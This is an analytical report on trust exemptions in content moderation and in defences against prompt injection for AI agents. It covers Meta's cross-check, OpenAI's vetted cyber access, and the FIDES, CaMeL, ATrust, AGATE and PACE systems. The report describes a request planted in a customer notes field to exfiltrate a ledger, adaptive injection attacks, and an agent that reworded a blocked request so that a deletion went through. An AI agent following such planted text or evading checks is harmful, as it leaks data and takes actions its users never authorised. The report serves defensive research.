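None of these studies shows that any platform skips AI detection because a file has a valid record. Young and colleagues compared how platforms displayed an AI-made picture that carried a record. LinkedIn showed the record automatically, while their examples from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube showed labels that appeared after the user declared that they had used AI. These examples don't show which checks the platforms run. Nemecek and colleagues know of no deployed system that compares a file's record with its watermark, but a platform that doesn't compare them may still run a separate detector on every picture.

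The shortcut is a natural next step, though. Young and colleagues recommend AI detectors as a last resort for files that haven't been signed, watermarked or fingerprinted. An operator who followed that order strictly would never run a detector on a file with a valid record. Regulation may also make records more prominent. According to Young and colleagues, from January 2027 California's AI Transparency Act will require large platforms to look for standard provenance data and show users what it reliably indicates about a file's origin.

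The better the detector, the more a platform would lose by skipping it. Young and colleagues speculate that Microsoft's detectors are about 95% accurate on pictures from known generators when nobody is trying to fool them. If that means a miss rate of 5%, and 10% of fakes have a valid record, skipping the detector for pictures with a valid record would raise the overall miss rate from 5% to 14.5%. But they cite research showing that deliberate attacks could reduce the share of fakes some detectors caught to below 30%. At a miss rate of 70%, the same shortcut would raise the overall rate only to 73%.

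Valid records could be more useful for correcting false alarms. Suppose a platform receives a million pictures a day, 1% of them AI-made, and its detector is wrong 5% of the time in both directions. It will flag 9,500 AI-made pictures and 49,500 genuine ones, so about five in six of its flags will be wrong. A trusted record from a well-protected camera would be good evidence that a flagged picture is genuine. The platform could use such records to decide which flags to overrule, after checking for revocation and for a contradictory watermark. It would still have to run the detector on every picture, so the main benefit would be fewer errors.

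The remaining false alarms would affect people without signing cameras. Young and colleagues expect that as provenance records become common, viewers may grow suspicious of media without them, such as footage of human rights abuses filmed by citizens with no signing device available.

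## Accounts exempted from automated review

An account exemption covers everything the holder submits, including posts and requests written after the operator granted it, whereas a signed record covers only one photograph. The exemption can be as broad as a command rule that approves a whole interpreter. One of the best-documented examples is cross-check, a programme run by Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal described the programme using documents from Frances Haugen, a former employee. Meta then asked for advice from the Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions. The Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program*, published in December 2022, contains most of the publicly available statistics on the programme.

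### How cross-check worked

In *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (2021), Meta says it uses cross-check to prevent mistaken enforcement. During the Board's inquiry, Meta was attempting about 100 million enforcement actions on posts every day. Even with 99% accuracy, it would have made a million mistakes a day.

For most users, Meta removes a post or covers it with a warning once software or a reviewer finds that it breaks the rules. A post from a listed account stayed up while more people reviewed it. If a regional team agreed that the post broke the rules, a central team reviewed it again and could make exceptions, for example because it was newsworthy. Only the central team could order a removal. It could also consult Meta's lawyers, policy staff and communications staff, or pass the case to senior executives.

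Listed accounts received more inspection than other accounts. But their posts were exempt from automatic removal, so a harmful post could do damage before the inspection finished.

The extra reviews also favoured the account holder, because any reviewer could end the process by clearing the post. Suppose each reviewer wrongly clears 10% of the posts that break the rules. Two further reviewers would clear 1 − 0.9² = 19% of them, and four would clear 34%. The real figures would differ, since later reviewers had more expertise and people tend to make the same mistakes.

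A separate system, which Meta called "technical corrections", was a full trust shortcut. Each correction stopped Meta from enforcing one rule against one account, almost regardless of what software or reviewers found. Meta applied about a thousand corrections a day. It admitted that different teams had sometimes added corrections to the same account until many of Meta's rules no longer had any effect on it.

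### Who was on the list

Haugen's disclosures showed that cross-check covered millions of accounts, according to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board finds cross-check puts 'business concerns' ahead of human rights*. Meta declined to show the Oversight Board the list of accounts, citing users' privacy, and supplied limited data about them almost five months after the first request.

Meta defended the programme with examples such as journalists in war zones, but it had no systematic way to find journalists or human rights defenders who needed protection. By contrast, a dedicated team made sure eligible government officials were on the list. Businesses could qualify based on how much they spent or earned on Meta's apps. Meta also considered how senior an executive would have to get involved if it made a mistake. A single employee could add an account without anyone reviewing the decision.

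The United States and Canada accounted for 9% of Facebook's monthly users, but 20% of the listed accounts and 42% of the posts reviewed through the list. Meta earned about three times as much per user in those countries as in Europe.

### Days of delay

Meta aimed to finish the regional review within 12 to 120 hours, depending on how serious the suspected violation was. A final decision took more than five days on average, but about 12 days for posts from the United States and 17 for posts from Afghanistan and Syria. One post waited 222 days. Meta told the Board that people see most posts soon after they appear, so a removal after five days prevents little of the harm.

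The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that the footballer Neymar had posted a video with intimate images of another person without consent. An internal review found that users had viewed the video 56 million times before Meta removed it more than a day later. Meta blamed the delay on a backlog. It would normally have disabled the account, but it only removed the content.

Was it reasonable to leave flagged posts up? That depends partly on the overturn rate, the share of flagged posts that later reviewers cleared. Call this share *o*. Let *B* be the harm of hiding an innocent post until the review ends, and *H* the harm of leaving a guilty one up for the same time. Hiding every flagged post costs *oB* on average, and leaving every one up costs (1 − *o*)*H*. Leaving posts up does less harm only if

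*H*/*B* < *o*/(1 − *o*).

For listed accounts, the overturn rate ranged from 30% to 90% in different periods. At 90%, leaving flagged posts up is better if a post that breaks the rules does less than nine times as much harm as hiding one that doesn't. At 30%, that threshold falls to about 0.43 times. For intimate images posted without consent, leaving posts up would almost certainly be worse at either rate, since delaying an innocent video by a day usually does little harm.

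The overturn rate is an imperfect guide because lenient reviewers would raise it. Meta gave the Board no evidence that it tracked whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than ordinary ones.

### What Meta changed

The Board made 32 recommendations. Meta agreed to implement 11 fully and 15 in part, declined five and was still assessing one. It promised to clear the backlog and to try to stop technical corrections from shielding anyone from enforcement for very severe violations. The Board also wanted Meta to remove or hide severe content during the review. Meta agreed, and said it already removed extremely severe content at that stage.

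Other changes were weaker than the Board had asked for. The Board wanted at least two people to approve each new entry, but Meta said this would take staff away from urgent cases and offered audits and training instead. Meta also would not remove an account from the list for repeated violations alone, though violations could bring forward the account's next audit, which for most entries took place once a year. It declined to base decisions on past overturn rates because that could create a presumption of guilt. This objection is fair if the rates are used to judge a post, but less so if they are used to decide whether the post stays visible until it is judged.

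Meta also refused to mark listed accounts publicly. It argued that marks would encourage abuse of the system and show attackers which accounts to target. The Board had recognised that people might try to take over these accounts, but thought extra account security could reduce the risk. Secrecy gives limited protection, since many users already assume that celebrities are on the list.

The Oversight Board's *Q2 2023 Transparency Report* records real progress. The list of technical corrections had shrunk by 55%, and Meta reported that it had cleared the backlog for listed accounts. For 90% of the reviews opened in the first half of 2023, resolution took 96% less time than in the previous six months. With that reduction, a five-day review would take about five hours. The figure leaves out the other 10% of reviews, which may include the slowest and hardest cases.

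In April 2024 Meta changed the name of the list-based review to Secondary Sensitive Entity Review. Meta's page on the Board's recommendations dates from October 2024. Little seems to have become public since then about how well the programme works, and the newer evidence concerns advertisers.

### Advertisers with protected accounts

In 2023 Meta began sending big spenders' flagged ads to human reviewers instead of enforcing its rules automatically. Search Engine Land's *Meta gave special content moderation treatment to top advertisers*, which summarises a Financial Times report on internal documents, puts the threshold at $1,500 a day. Spending is a poor credential against fraud because a fraudster who already spends that much on ads gets the protection at no extra cost.

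In December 2025, Reuters described a similar arrangement in China, also from internal documents. The articles appear on the Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. Meta sells most of its Chinese advertising through 11 large agencies, which place their clients' ads in foreign countries. When automated systems flagged an ad from one of these agencies' accounts, the ad kept running until a person reviewed it, which could take days or never happen. One Meta document called the delay "adequate for scammers to accomplish their objectives".

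The agencies could share their accounts with smaller resellers, so Meta often didn't know whose ads it was protecting. A Reuters reporter told resellers he wanted to run banned ads and got access to accounts for $30 or less each. His ads, which promised a return of 10% a week, ran for a week and reached more than 20,000 people. This shows that outsiders could rent the accounts, but the protection may not be why the ads stayed up, because Meta's systems may never have flagged them. If a credential costs $30 and a successful scam earns $1,000, the audit-rate formula gives a rate of about 97%.

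In May 2025 Meta's staff examined 800 accounts that had run $28 million of prohibited ads in a month. More than 75% of the spending came from accounts with partner protection (*c* > 0.75 in the earlier notation). Better automated detection could have promptly stopped less than a quarter of that spending, because flagged ads on the protected accounts would have kept running. The figure doesn't prove that the protection attracted fraud, since most honest Chinese ads presumably came through the same agencies.

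An employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies that controlled the accounts, and a colleague said no, because "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team proposed closing accounts responsible for only $2.8 million of the monthly total. According to other documents seen by Reuters, some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes without losing access, while Meta blocked a small advertiser only after at least eight flags for financial fraud.

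Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, said the documents Reuters cited in its earlier report on scam ads gave a selective view of the company's approach. He said the figures in the May document weren't final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts as a result. He also said automated systems had blocked or removed 46 million ads from Chinese partners over 18 months, usually before users saw them. Meta took down its public directory of recommended agencies and said it was reviewing that programme.

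### Vetted users of AI models

AI companies also exempt some accounts because a request alone may not show whether the user means harm. A defender testing a fix and a criminal can send the same request for code that exploits a software flaw. A filter that checks only the request has to allow both or block both, so the company considers who sent it.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes how OpenAI treated vetted accounts in May 2026. In one example, a user asks for code that demonstrates a published flaw, and the standard GPT-5.5 refuses. If OpenAI has vetted the user and admitted them to Trusted Access, the same model writes the code, because OpenAI's classifiers refuse fewer such requests from that account. It still won't run the code against a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered to a smaller group under stronger verification,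 builds a tool for running it against a live system and tries the tool on a local test service.

Trusted Access covers work such as finding flaws, analysing malware and checking that a fix works. OpenAI says its safeguards still block credential theft, the deployment of malware and attacks on other people's systems. It also monitors for misuse.

OpenAI says wider access will require more confidence about who is using the model, which systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorised. Verifying an account holder mainly establishes who is using the model. In OpenAI's example, the request to GPT-5.5-Cyber names a live target but includes no evidence that the user is authorised to attack it.

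OpenAI requires login methods that resist phishing, in which a fake page tricks someone into giving up a password, to make accounts harder to steal. Since June 1, 2026, individuals who use the most permissive models have had to turn on its Advanced Account Security. An organisation can instead attest that its own login system resists phishing, and OpenAI relies on that statement. A thief who still gets in has the exemption until someone notices, and OpenAI's announcement sets no deadline for withdrawing access.

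Vetted users' accounts became more valuable to steal in 2026, when OpenAI gave those users a more permissive model. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reported that OpenAI divided Daybreak, its wider security programme, into Blue and Red tiers in August. The new model for vetted users, GPT-5.6-Cyber, completed 95% of advanced security requests in an internal test, compared with 1.5% for the standard model, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cybersecurity Programme, Launches More Permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber Model*.

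GPT-6 Cyber followed in November. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that OpenAI at first limited it to a small number of approved customers because of the damage it could do in the wrong hands. Customers need both approval for the model and membership of the Red tier, which requires single sign-on and multi-factor login, according to *GPT-6-Cyber* from the software directory TrustList.

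Login security doesn't help when a legitimate account holder's purpose changes. A tester who has a client's permission on Monday can use the same account against someone else on Friday. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. That should restrain an overeager agent, but a dishonest user can set a false scope. The defence against such a user has to come from the remaining checks. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*, reported that OpenAI had tightened its safeguards against misuse and trained the model to be more cautious about users' intentions.

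### How well the case for exemptions holds up

Wrongful removals are a problem, and Meta's have included a post about breast cancer symptoms and a news outlet's report on the Taliban. But a list of important accounts seems a poor way to find such mistakes. Meta also ran a second review, open to flagged posts from any user. An algorithm chose the posts, partly by their likely reach and the chance of a mistake. It gave most weight to how sensitive the topic and the account were, so it still mattered who had posted. Reviewers cleared 70–80% of the posts it selected, a steadier rate than for listed accounts. If nobody reviewed a post within two to four days, Meta went back to its original decision, so a backlog couldn't protect a harmful post indefinitely. But Meta gave this review only the staff time left over from listed accounts, and probably removed many innocent posts when their time ran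 out.

The argument is stronger for security professionals. A model that completes 1.5% of their advanced requests is nearly useless to them, and inspecting a request can't reveal the user's identity if the request doesn't contain it. OpenAI's exemption is also limited to one kind of work, whereas Meta's list covered almost anything an account posted.

Meta's experience with advertisers still gives reason for caution, because strangers bought protected status for $30 and Meta hesitated to withdraw it from customers who brought in revenue. OpenAI's login rules make its accounts harder to pass on, though an approved organisation's employees can still misuse them. OpenAI also earns money from the customers it vets, but a serious attack using its model could cost it far more than their fees.

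An exemption for the accounting firm's senior partners would be much harder to justify. Their uploads may be no safer than anyone else's, even if the partners complain loudest when a filter blocks their email. If an agent works through a partner's account and reads messages from strangers, the exemption also covers anything a hidden instruction in those messages leads the agent to send.

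## Limiting what a trusted input can cause

Exempting a partner's account from inspection would do less harm if text from a stranger could never make the agent send a file. Several recent designs aim for this. They still use credentials as evidence of where data came from, but a credential can't authorise an action by itself.

Suppose the accounting firm's agent reads customer records through a database tool that signs every reply. An employee asks the agent to summarise the record of one customer, a bakery, and email the summary to her manager. The record has a notes field that customers can fill in through the firm's website. Someone has used the field to plant a request to send the bakery's ledger to an outside address. The signature is valid, because the database did return exactly this text.

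Rejecting the record would leave the agent without the notes it needs for its summary, so it should use the facts in the notes without following the request. *PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as a rule: the user and the operator decide what the agent does and to whom, and outside data may only supply details. For example, an invoice can supply the amount of a payment but not the account that receives it. The paper's system learns this rule from examples, so it can misapply the rule. Other designs enforce similar rules in ordinary code, which persuasive text can't influence.

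### Labels that travel with the data

The main technique is information-flow control, which attaches labels to data and tracks the labels as a program copies and combines the data. Dorothy Denning published a mathematical model of it in 1976. Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft adapted it for AI agents in a system called FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025).

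Each piece of data has two labels. The integrity label is "trusted" or "untrusted", depending on whether an attacker could have written the data. The confidentiality label lists who may read the data. In the example, the employee's request is trusted, and so are the bakery's name and account number, because only the firm's staff can enter them. The notes are untrusted. Only staff may read the record or the ledger.

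When the agent combines data, the result is only as trusted as its least trusted part, so a text that draws on both the account number and the notes is untrusted. Combining data also narrows who may read it. If group *R*₁ may read one document and group *R*₂ another, only people in both groups, *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, may read a text made from the two.

Language models complicate this because nobody can reliably tell which parts of a model's input affected its output. The simplest form of the method therefore gives everything the model writes the combined label of everything it has read so far.

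Before each tool call, a fixed program checks the labels against a policy. Costa and colleagues give two basic rules:

- An action with consequences may go ahead only if the agent chose it, and its arguments, using trusted data alone.
- A message may go out only if every recipient is allowed to read what it contains.

The planted request breaks both rules, because the agent would be acting on the notes and the outside address is not one of the ledger's permitted readers. The signature helps show that the record is genuine, but it does not count as permission under either rule. The second rule has much the same purpose as OpenAI's exact-address check, which also tests whether a request could reveal private data.

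Unfortunately, the first rule also blocks the email that the employee wanted. Once the agent has read the notes, anything it decides to do counts as untrusted. FIDES solves this by hiding the notes from the model that plans the work:

1. The planning model calls the database tool. It sees the bakery's name and account number, but FIDES puts a placeholder where the notes would be.
2. The planning model asks a second, isolated model to summarise the text behind the placeholder. This model has no tools. FIDES stores the summary behind another placeholder and labels it untrusted.
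3. The planning model addresses an email to the manager, with the new placeholder as its body.
4. The policy program confirms that the choice of tool and recipient came from trusted data and that the manager may read the record. The policy for this tool allows an untrusted body, so FIDES inserts the summary and sends the email.

The planted request reaches only the isolated model, which can't send anything. The request can still spoil the summary, for instance by making the model return a blank one. The summary might also repeat the request, and the manager might act on it.

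Sometimes the planning model has to learn something from untrusted text. If the employee asks the agent to book a call if the customer wants one, the planning model has to find out from the notes whether the customer does. FIDES can restrict the isolated model's answer to yes or no. An attacker could still trigger an unwanted call, but couldn't use that answer to specify a file or an address.

Costa and colleagues prove that these checks can prevent the agent from passing secret data directly to someone who shouldn't have it. The proof doesn't cover indirect leaks. If the agent chooses between two harmless actions based on a secret, anyone who sees the choice learns something about the secret.

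CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues proposed in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), fixes the plan even earlier. Its planning model writes a program from the user's request before it sees any tool output. In the example, the program would fetch the record, have an isolated model summarise the notes, and then email the summary to the manager. The program has no step that sends the ledger, and the planted request can't add one.

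### What the protection costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and messaging software. They counted 152 successful attacks on an ordinary GPT-4o agent without policy checks and none on FIDES with policy checks. AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three successes against FIDES, but they excluded these after inspecting them. One reason they gave for such exclusions was that the policy permitted the action, so the zero means that no attack broke the policy.

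The ordinary agent was just as secure once it had the same policy checks. The placeholders in FIDES mainly recover some of the usefulness that the checks take away. These figures are simple averages over the four kinds of software, with no attack under way:

| Agent, using GPT-4o | Policy checks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Off | 84% |
| Ordinary | On | 42% |
| FIDES | On | 50% |

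Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than the ordinary agent when both have policy checks. FIDES scored 34 points lower than an unprotected agent. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, its lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew to 16 points, mostly because o1 handled the placeholders better. Both models are now old, and current ones would probably do better still. But some tasks ought to fail, such as the many banking tasks that tell the agent to open a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy should prevent.

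CaMeL reduced task completion more in a later test. In *ATrust*, Zhang and Lu (2026) ran it with five models on AgentDojo, and at most 0.6% of attacks succeeded with any of them. With no attack under way, CaMeL completed only 32–52% of tasks, compared with 67–90% for the same models without a defence. They also tested it on AgentDyn, whose 60 longer tasks often require the agent to follow legitimate instructions it finds along the way, and CaMeL completed none of them when there was no attack.

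Zhang and Lu were promoting a competing system, and the test setup can make a large difference to CaMeL's results. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains that the planning model has to know the format of a tool's reply before it sees one. AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions don't give the format, so the original CaMeL evaluation added it. A test without this information would make CaMeL look less useful than it is. But better descriptions wouldn't solve the problem AgentDyn poses. If a web page contains the next step of a task, a program written before the agent opened the page can't include that step.

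Fixed attacks can also make a defence look stronger than it is. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences with software that rewrites an attack according to how often earlier versions succeeded. PIGuard, a filter that had blocked every fixed attack on a GPT-4o-mini agent, let 28% of the rewritten ones succeed. Some designs that restrict the agent's actions still protected it, but most of the defences either were insecure or made the agent considerably less useful. Attacks succeeded much more often when the user let outside content determine the action. The employee in the example is safer asking for a summary than telling the agent to deal with whatever the customer wants.

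### Who decides the labels

These systems depend on accurate labels. In the FIDES tests, Costa and colleagues labelled a field untrusted if the benchmark contained an attack that used it. They did this to get a clear baseline, and it is a reasonable way to test enforcement. But their result assumes perfect labels, and a real firm has no list of the fields attackers will use.

It is easy to mislabel a signed database. In their threat model, Costa and colleagues give a corporate database as an example of a source that returns trusted, confidential information. If the firm labelled its whole database as trusted and confidential, the planning model would read the notes, and the rule on consequential actions would no longer stop the planted request. The rule on recipients would still protect the ledger. But neither rule would stop a planted request to change the bakery's bank details, because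 that change sends no secret to anyone.

Omitting a label can be worse. Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework in May 2026 as an experimental feature. Data from an unlabelled tool counts as trusted and public by default, according to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026). If the firm forgot to label its database tool, it would lose both protections. Microsoft has asked developers whether "untrusted" would be a better default.

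Microsoft also acknowledges that its rule for combining labels can be too conservative. A developer whose agent keeps getting blocked has a reason to relabel the source as trusted. The framework can request human approval instead of blocking, but this relies on human reviewers, and tired reviewers missed most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, show why the firm may not avoid the problem even if it vets the tool thoroughly before approving it. They describe two versions of a mail tool with identical code, which simply sends the text it receives. One version comes with written instructions to use a fixed template, and the other with instructions to copy a password into the message. They prove that a review that reaches the same verdict on both versions can't justify removing later checks from either. The proof doesn't apply to a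 review that can tell the versions apart, but no review can cover notes that customers haven't written yet.

The objection about labels weakens the claim that these systems stop all attacks, but it doesn't make them useless. A database administrator can find out who can write to a field and test the answer, whereas a filter has to judge every new message correctly. Still, an attacker who finds one mislabelled field can keep using it until someone corrects the label.

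### Checks that can only lower trust

Costa and colleagues suggest that a system might upgrade a document from untrusted to trusted after an injection detector clears it, though they warn against relying too heavily on such detectors. This could help correct the labels, but it would also create a new trust shortcut. If the detector missed 5% of planted requests, those requests would gain a trusted label and the power to trigger actions. An attacker could also reword a request until it passed.

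In *Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026), a content check may lower an input's trust level but never raise it. If the detector misses the request planted in the notes, the notes stay at the low level their source gave them and still can't authorise an action. Comparing a photograph's signed record with its watermark can work the same way, if a conflict leads to closer inspection.

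In this system, an input's trust level depends on how it arrives. The levels, from highest to lowest, are the operator's instructions, the user's request, retrieved documents, and results from the web or other tools. The bakery's record is a tool result, so it gets the lowest level even if it is signed. When inputs are combined, the result gets the lowest level among them. A level can rise only through a separate authorisation that the content can't forge. A program outside the model takes the operation from the most trusted instruction and allows an action only if the inputs that control it are trusted enough.

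The system also tries to protect the wording of the answer. The model first rewrites less trusted text as plain facts, leaving out any commands. It then receives each text in a block labeled with its trust level. These steps rely on the model's judgment, so Shkolnikov measured how well they work and proved only the limits on actions.

| Claim | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Less trusted text can't change the operation or authorise an action | Proof, with a check of 8,729 label combinations | No exceptions |
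| The answer doesn't follow planted instructions | Test on documents not used for tuning | 94% defended, up from 27% |
| The same, when the attacker adapts | 30 scenarios for each main type of attacker | 87% defended |
| The answers remain useful | 30 tasks without attacks | 73% done well, down from 77% |

The proof assumes that the operator assigns every input to the right channel and that nobody has tampered with the program that enforces the rules. It would not apply to a firm that fed customers' notes into the channel meant for the firm's own instructions.

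The measured results need more caution. The quality drop of about 4% is a single answer, 22 good ones instead of 23. With only 30 scenarios, the true rate behind the 87% could plausibly be from 70% to 95%. All the tests used one model, Gemma 4 26B. The 27% baseline is also very weak, because it comes from a model that received instructions and documents together in one prompt. In a smaller development test, a defensive prompt alone cut the share of planted instructions that the model followed from 67–92% to 0–33%. The full system did better, but its advantage over a defensive prompt is smaller than its advantage over the 27% baseline.

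The failures were fairly mild. In one, the model had to summarise the relationship between two characters and wrote a haiku instead. In the adaptive tests, every successful attack changed the task or format of the answer, and none authorised an action. An odd summary of the bakery's record would be a nuisance, but a stolen ledger could be a disaster, so it makes sense to require proof that the theft can't happen and accept a measured failure rate for the summary.

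### Permissions that run out

Labels record where data came from. The firm also has to decide exactly what an approval covers and for how long. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), published in September, describes a system whose permissions expire and run out with use.

If the employee approves the email to her manager, AGATE records the session, a hash of the tool's name and exact arguments, an expiry time and the number of uses left. By default, the approval lasts 30 minutes and covers three uses. If the agent changes the recipient or attaches the ledger, the hash no longer matches and the agent has to ask again. AGATE accepts approvals only from the software that runs the agent, so a claim in the notes that the manager has already approved the transfer has no effect.

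An operator can also authorise some requests in advance, which is less strict. When a request has several recipients, AGATE may accept it even if only one of them matches the authorisation. If the operator has authorised emails to the manager, an email to both the manager and a stranger could pass.

Permission to use a tool doesn't exempt the data sent through it from inspection. AGATE stores fingerprints of short passages the agent has read and looks for them in requests that leave the firm's working area. If it finds part of the ledger in an outgoing email, it can block the email even though the agent is allowed to use the email tool.

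Zhang and colleagues compiled records of 153 attacks that they had run against agents. That total includes attacks that the models refused, and it is not the number that AGATE stopped. In the tests without AGATE, harmful requests seemed to work better when they looked routine. Agents carried out 12 of 46 attacks whose text made the purpose fairly plain, and 23 of 52 that used ordinary business wording. The two sets contained different tasks, so the comparison is rough.

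In one test of AGATE, a memory file contained a false claim that the user had given standing approval for refunds. AGATE blocked the refund because the operator had not listed the refund tool as allowed. Broad allowlist entries weaken AGATE too, because if the operator had allowed the tool in general, the request would have passed the authorisation check and faced only the check on its data.

The data check has a serious weakness in that an agent can get past it by rewording a request. In a simulated mailbox, AGATE blocked a request because it matched text from a registered source. The agent then rewrote the arguments, and a request for permanent deletion went through. Translation or paraphrase can also defeat the match, so the check might miss a summary of the ledger even though it would block a copy. In the example, the approval for the exact recipient would still give the firm a second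 defence.

The check also interferes with ordinary work. It blocked the agent eight times across six of 11 harmless file-processing tasks. Five of those blocks stopped the agent from legitimately reusing text it had read, two were false matches on file names, and one correctly applied the operator's policy. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure whether the agent still finished these tasks. They also didn't run the same attacks on the same agent with and without AGATE, so they have no figure for how much protection it adds.

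### When narrow trust loses information

Zhang and Lu worry about the opposite mistake, trusting so little that the agent can't do its job. In their example, a user wants the agent to book a restaurant table using login details stored in a file. A defence that trusts only the user's words can't verify the email address and password in the file, so it blocks the booking. Another defence finds an injection on the restaurant's web page and discards the whole page, including the information the agent needs to make the booking.

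The ATrust system starts by trusting only the user's request. A small model trained for the purpose splits each new text into passages and marks each one as related or unrelated to the task. ATrust adds the related passages to what it trusts and uses the enlarged set to judge the next text. In the example, it would keep the notes about the bakery's account and, if it worked as intended, drop the request about the ledger as irrelevant to a summary.

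These are the results with GPT-4o:

| Benchmark | Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | None | 70.9% | 61.3% | 46.7% |
| AgentDojo | CaMeL | 33.9% | 33.1% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo | ATrust | 79.1% | 66.8% | 1.2% |
| AgentDyn | None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| AgentDyn | CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| AgentDyn | ATrust | 63.3% | 61.1% | 4.4% |

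ATrust blocked most attacks, and the agent completed more tasks than with no defence, possibly because ATrust also removes harmless clutter. The improvement on AgentDyn was about six of 60 tasks. When nobody was attacking, the agent using GPT-4o-mini completed slightly fewer tasks with ATrust than without it. ATrust used only 9–16% more tokens.

Zhang and Lu then stopped ATrust from adding to its trusted set, so that it judged every text against the original request alone. With GPT-4o-mini on AgentDyn, the share of tasks completed under attack fell only from 46.2% to 42.6%, but successful attacks rose from 3.6% to 14.0%. So the growing set mainly improved security. The agent's usefulness seems to come more from keeping the relevant parts of a document rather than discarding it all.

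ATrust's weakness is that it lets text earn trust through its content, which Shkolnikov's rule forbids. When the researchers added a sentence claiming that all sources were trusted and useful, the attack success rate rose from 3.6% to 12.1%. Even a 4.4% success rate is high if the attacker can keep trying. If attempts were independent, 16 of them would give the attacker about an even chance of getting the ledger. A fixed rule against sending the ledger outside would stop every attempt, provided the labels were correct.

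The two approaches could work together, with a relevance model choosing what the agent reads and a fixed policy limiting what it can do. The policy doesn't have to rely only on the user's exact words. In the restaurant example, it could let the agent read the login details from the file the user named but enter them only on the restaurant's site.

The PACE results suggest that narrow permissions need not reduce usefulness much. Li and colleagues' system derives permissions from the user's request and limits their purpose, resources, arguments, budget and duration. Over eight benchmarks, it reduced normal usefulness by at most three points. An adaptive attacker failed on all 30 targets, though that is still compatible with a true success rate of nearly 10%. The proofs cover a stricter version of the system than the one tested. The tested version could restore a blocked call or alter a call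 without checking it again.

### Questions to settle for any shortcut

An operator also has to decide how much harm a trusted input may cause if the trust is misplaced. Shi and colleagues suggest dividing a score for trust by a score for the action's risk. The system would act when the ratio is high, ask a person when it is moderate, and refuse when it is low. The rule correctly requires more trust for riskier actions, but a strong enough credential could justify almost any action. A fixed limit on consequences avoids this problem because it applies however good the credential looks.

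For the database tool, a modest shortcut would let fields that only staff can write skip deep inspection when the signature is valid. The notes should always get deep inspection, because anyone can fill in the form for free, and the earlier formula gives an audit rate of 100% when the credential costs an attacker nothing. Random audits of the staff fields would show whether customers' text has started appearing in them, for example after someone connects the web form to a new field. The periods and the audit rate in this table are only illustrations.

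| Question | Answer for the signed database tool |
|---|---|
| What does the credential attest? | The firm's database returned exactly this record. The signature doesn't show who wrote the notes or whether they are true. |
| Which check does it replace? | Deep inspection of the fields that only staff can write. The notes still get that inspection, and every action still faces the policy check. |
| What is its scope? | Reading named fields of one customer's record for the current task. It gives no permission to send, change or delete anything. |
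| When does it expire? | A signed reply expires after five minutes, so that nobody can reuse an old one. The exemption ends after 90 days, or sooner if the tool's code or list of fields changes. |
| How does the firm revoke it? | An administrator withdraws the signing key. The system also marks everything the tool has already returned as untrusted, including text in the agent's memory. |
| What is the audit rate? | 10% of exempt fields, chosen at random and inspected before the agent uses them. |
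| What is the largest consequence it permits? | A misleading summary in an email to the manager. Nothing in the record can choose a recipient, attach a file or change an account. |
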